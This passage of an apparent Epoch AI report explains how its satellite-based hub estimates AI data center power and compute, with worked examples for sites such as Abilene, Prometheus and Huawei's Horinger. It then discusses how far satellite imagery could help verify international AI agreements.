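| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | Epoch estimate, from the S-1, cooling and turbines |
| Fayetteville | March 2026, "borderline" | Not reached | 636 MW | 763 MW | Epoch estimate |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached by end of November | 676 MW | 811 MW | Epoch estimate |
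| Abilene | July 2026 | About 1 November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | Epoch estimate for two buildings; Oracle statement for six |

All five forecasts were too early. Three sites reached 1 GW in 2026 by Epoch's estimates, about two to four months later than forecast. Fayetteville and Prometheus would still be below 1 GW at a peak PUE of 1.4, with 890 and 946 MW respectively.

At Fayetteville, the main error was in the size of the site rather than the speed of construction. Epoch correctly dated the start of operations to October 2025, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also reports. But Epoch now expects Microsoft's capacity there to stay at 636 MW. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, and Epoch does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

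Prometheus had 368 MW of IT power in May 2026, the month of the forecast. Part of the shortfall came from buildings that Epoch had wrongly counted as AI capacity and excluded in April. The rest of the site also took longer, partly because many of the tents depend on two new gas plants. Cleanview lists both as under construction, with completion planned for the third quarter of 2026. The 676 MW in the table is based on both plants running fully by 30 November, a date Epoch took from project documents and progress visible in drone images. On Epoch's current schedule, Prometheus would pass 1 GW in July 2027, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2.

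Outside evidence is strongest for the delay at Abilene. The six buildings in Oracle's September statement come to about 865 MW of total facility power, so the site had not reached 1 GW two months after the forecast date. No outside source in Epoch's records confirms when any of the three sites crossed 1 GW.

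## From megawatts to AI compute, and what the estimates are used for

### From power to chips

Two sites with the same power can have very different amounts of computing capacity, depending on their chips. To estimate that capacity, Epoch first works out how many chips the power could run:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power of one AI chip alone, which manufacturers usually publish. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead is the factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the servers. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For other chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. With that factor, a 1 kW chip needs 1.74 kW of IT power.

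One building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power. Each of its GPUs uses about 1.2 kW, or 2.09 kW after multiplying by 1.74 to cover both overheads, so the building can run about 49,000 of them. Epoch's figure is about 50,000, the number Crusoe disclosed. This is an easy test of the formula, because Crusoe also disclosed the power and the factor of 1.74 comes from the same kind of hardware.

Nvidia's product names can cause a factor-of-two error in GPU counts. A GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200 GPUs, so an NVL72 has 36 GB200s but 72 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The power calculation can help determine which is meant. Read literally, 50,000 GB200s would be 100,000 GPUs, which would need about 209 MW, twice what an Abilene building has.

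The next step is to multiply the number of chips by the performance of each. Epoch uses the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, because to its knowledge most leading training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia normally advertises this rate "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. That doubles the number but doesn't help with most work, so Epoch halves it. For Nvidia's H100, an older GPU that serves as the unit of comparison, 3,958 trillion operations per second becomes 1,979 trillion. Dividing a site's total performance by this number gives its capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e):

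H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Each GPU at Abilene counts as about 2.5 H100e, and Epoch's figure for a whole building is about 127,000 H100e. These figures reflect theoretical peak performance and leave out memory and networking, which also affect how fast a real job runs. Companies often run finished models with smaller number formats, where the ratio between two chips can differ.

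The table shows how much the chips matter. It uses the figures Epoch AI listed on 27 November 2026, a few days before Epoch raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, and adds Huawei's Horinger site.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
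| Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Fayetteville | Nvidia | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |

New Carlisle had the most power of any site in the hub but ranked third in compute.

### Working out which chips a site has

When a company has not disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers the type from its separate estimates of which company owns which chips, assuming chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and TPU v7. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s.

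When Epoch uses chip ownership data to decide which chips are in a data center, it uses only the parts that don't depend on its data center estimates. Otherwise the reasoning would be circular, because its estimate of the chips xAI owns comes from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its estimate for Amazon relies partly on its analysis of Amazon's.

The inference works best for a company that buys mostly one kind of chip at a time. If a company buys several kinds, its total purchases do not show which building each kind went to. Assuming the wrong chip can affect the compute estimate as much as a large error in the power estimate. By the ratios in the table, a 100 MW site would have about 79,000 H100e with Amazon's chips and about 120,000 with Nvidia's.

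### Huawei Horinger

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is a harder case than Abilene because Huawei has not disclosed how many chips are there. Cottier and Bye (2026) worked through every step of the estimate for Epoch in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

Cottier and Bye first had to decide which buildings were for AI. All three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. One North building has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so installation was probably no longer under way. AI servers would need far more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left the North zone out.

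That left four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Their racks may not all be full, so Epoch AI multiplies this capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which gives about 216 MW. Three of the buildings, with 170 MW between them, were running by August 2026. For the fourth, a local government announced a completion filing in September, and Epoch allows three more months to install the servers.

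To work out which chips the three buildings hold, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month lag. They got about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, based on Huawei's disclosures. The total is 81,000 H100e, nearly all of it from the 910Cs, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Much of that width comes from uncertainty about power. At Horinger, Epoch's usual 80% margin for IT power, a factor of 1.4, would give a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the corresponding 90% range is about 53,000 to 125,000. Other steps must therefore add some uncertainty, especially on the low side.

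The 76% rack occupancy figure is uncertain because it covers the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, and Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e if every rack were in use and fall to about 54,000 if half were. The overhead factor is also uncertain because Epoch's default for chips from other companies comes from an Nvidia server. If Huawei's servers need more power for networking, the same 170 MW would run fewer chips.

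The split between the two Ascend models matters much less. Building 1, the only one estimated to contain 910Bs, has about 450 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 for the other two.

Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei had made enough chips. It had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11% of them. That is plausible, but so is half or twice as many chips, so the check could only have caught a very large error.

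Even so, the estimate for Horinger is good enough for Cottier and Bye's comparison with Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute, because it has 5.6 times the IT power and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. The ratio would be about 8 at the top of Horinger's interval and about 31 at the bottom.

Epoch AI expects one more AI building at Horinger to open in February 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, which would bring the site to 351 MW and 141,000 H100e. The site would still have about an eighth of the compute that Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

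### Buildings that are not for AI

A power estimate is useful for estimating AI compute only if the building is used for AI. In April 2026, an industry expert familiar with Meta's Prometheus project told Epoch AI that six of the buildings it had counted there were not for AI. They were the first of the tents and five data centers that Epoch had mistaken for the ones Meta refitted with 129,000 H100s. Epoch removed all six, and its forecast of the finished site's compute fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

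The mistake did not come from measuring or counting the equipment. At Horinger, the zones differed so much that cooling alone was enough to tell them apart, but here Epoch needed someone who knew the project. The 129,000 GPUs are presumably in another building, so the correction affects the estimate for Prometheus more than any estimate of Meta's total compute.

### How much of the world's AI compute the hub covers

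Epoch AI estimates the hub's coverage by comparing the compute at the hub's sites with the total that chip companies have sold. According to Epoch AI, the 13 sites at launch in November 2025 had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide, or about 15%. By the end of March 2026, coverage was 26%. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

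Epoch calculated the 46% by dividing the hub's total by an estimate of the world's compute that comes from chip sales. Dividing the hub's total by 0.46 therefore only gives back that estimate. The satellite images add information about where the chips are and when they started running.

The missing sites also tend to be smaller or older, because Epoch looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It thinks the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Its search began in the United States, and it now accepts smaller sites abroad to get a better global balance. Differences between countries' totals in the hub therefore partly reflect how hard Epoch has looked in each.

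Comparing the largest sites in each country avoids much of this problem. Before comparing Horinger with Colossus 2, Cottier and Bye searched for AI data centers across China's major hubs and examined several of the biggest in depth. They found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one belonging to the company VNET and the other to Huawei.

The hub's data on who uses the chips is also weaker. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Amazon, Oracle and others, and often keep the terms secret. Satellite images do not show how a site's users divide the capacity, or whether the chips are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

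### Growth of the largest data center

The hub is best suited to questions about the largest sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for compute in a single data center had grown from about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to about 760,000 in late May 2026. Fitting an exponential trend to the successive records gave growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months.

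The trend depends on only about ten records, and the size and date of each are uncertain. For record-holding sites, Epoch expects its compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and its date to be within three months. To test the effect of such errors, it randomly varied the data 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. Most of the fits gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

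At least one of the records no longer looks right. In its June analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus was the largest site in late May, with 760,000 H100e. But Prometheus was not in the top five in Epoch's 27 November ranking, where the fifth-largest site had 637,000 H100e. Sites rarely lose chips, so Epoch has probably lowered its estimate for May. Without Prometheus, the record in May would be the 690,000 H100e that Epoch estimated for New Carlisle in March. That is about 10% lower, too small a difference to change the general trend.

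Epoch AI also predicted that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects two sites, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, to pass 3 million H100e around the end of that year. Given how the launch forecasts turned out, both may reach that capacity later than expected.

The largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, because a company can divide one site among several jobs or connect several sites to train one model.

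### Checking international agreements

If governments ever agree to limit AI development, each will want to check that the others are complying. Researchers disagree about how much satellite images could help.

The Federation of American Scientists describes an objection from late 2024 by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who later worked together on the supercomputer study behind Epoch's older database. They argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation agrees that images cannot show the chips, but replies that analysts can still use them to independently confirm visible equipment and construction progress, and to help make broad estimates of capacity.

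Epoch's results since then and SemiAnalysis' chiller count at Colossus 2 have weakened the objection about the number of chips. The chiller count led to the right number of GPUs, although SemiAnalysis knew which chips to expect. At Horinger, where there is less information, the uncertainty spans almost a factor of four.

Heim and Pilz's point about chip types still holds. Epoch infers chip types from sales and ownership, which is reasonable when companies buy chips openly, but a government breaking an agreement might use smuggled chips. If Horinger's three running buildings held Nvidia GPUs like those at Abilene, the cooling towers on the roof could look the same, but the same 170 MW would provide about 210,000 H100e, far above the top of the 90% interval.

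On power, the objection is weaker if an agreement limits a site's capacity than if it limits consumption.

Concealment is a further problem, because Epoch has tested its method only on sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include satellite images among ten ways of detecting violations, and note that one country can use them to monitor another without its permission. They expect infrared images to be especially useful because heat is hard to mask, but point out that a country could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

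A government could also spread its chips over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, which a government might split among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The world already has about 500 data centers of more than 10 MW. Even if splitting the work made it 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it. Scher and Thiergart think a government could also disguise the cooling at sites of this size.

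They therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onward, which is easier because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. They still favor monitoring data centers, and think searching for hidden ones might work if the limit were high, such as 50,000 chips, or about one building at Abilene. They also think focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the operator is less likely to have a government's resources for hiding them.

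*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, including Heim, 2025) gives satellite images a smaller role. It proposes six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It lists satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to these layers.

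That ranking makes sense for the agreements Baker and colleagues have in mind, which might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Checking such a rule requires knowing what the chips computed, which an image of a roof cannot show. Images could help with another part of the task Baker and colleagues describe, making sure that nobody has a large undeclared data center. The hub suggests that this is feasible for sites of hundreds of megawatts, at least when their owners are not hiding them. It offers much less assurance for smaller sites, since Epoch's central estimate is that more than half of the world's AI compute is still outside the hub.

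Nuclear inspectors already use satellite images in a similarly limited way. According to Wasil and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency compares the images with what governments report about their nuclear activities and uses them to plan on-site inspections.
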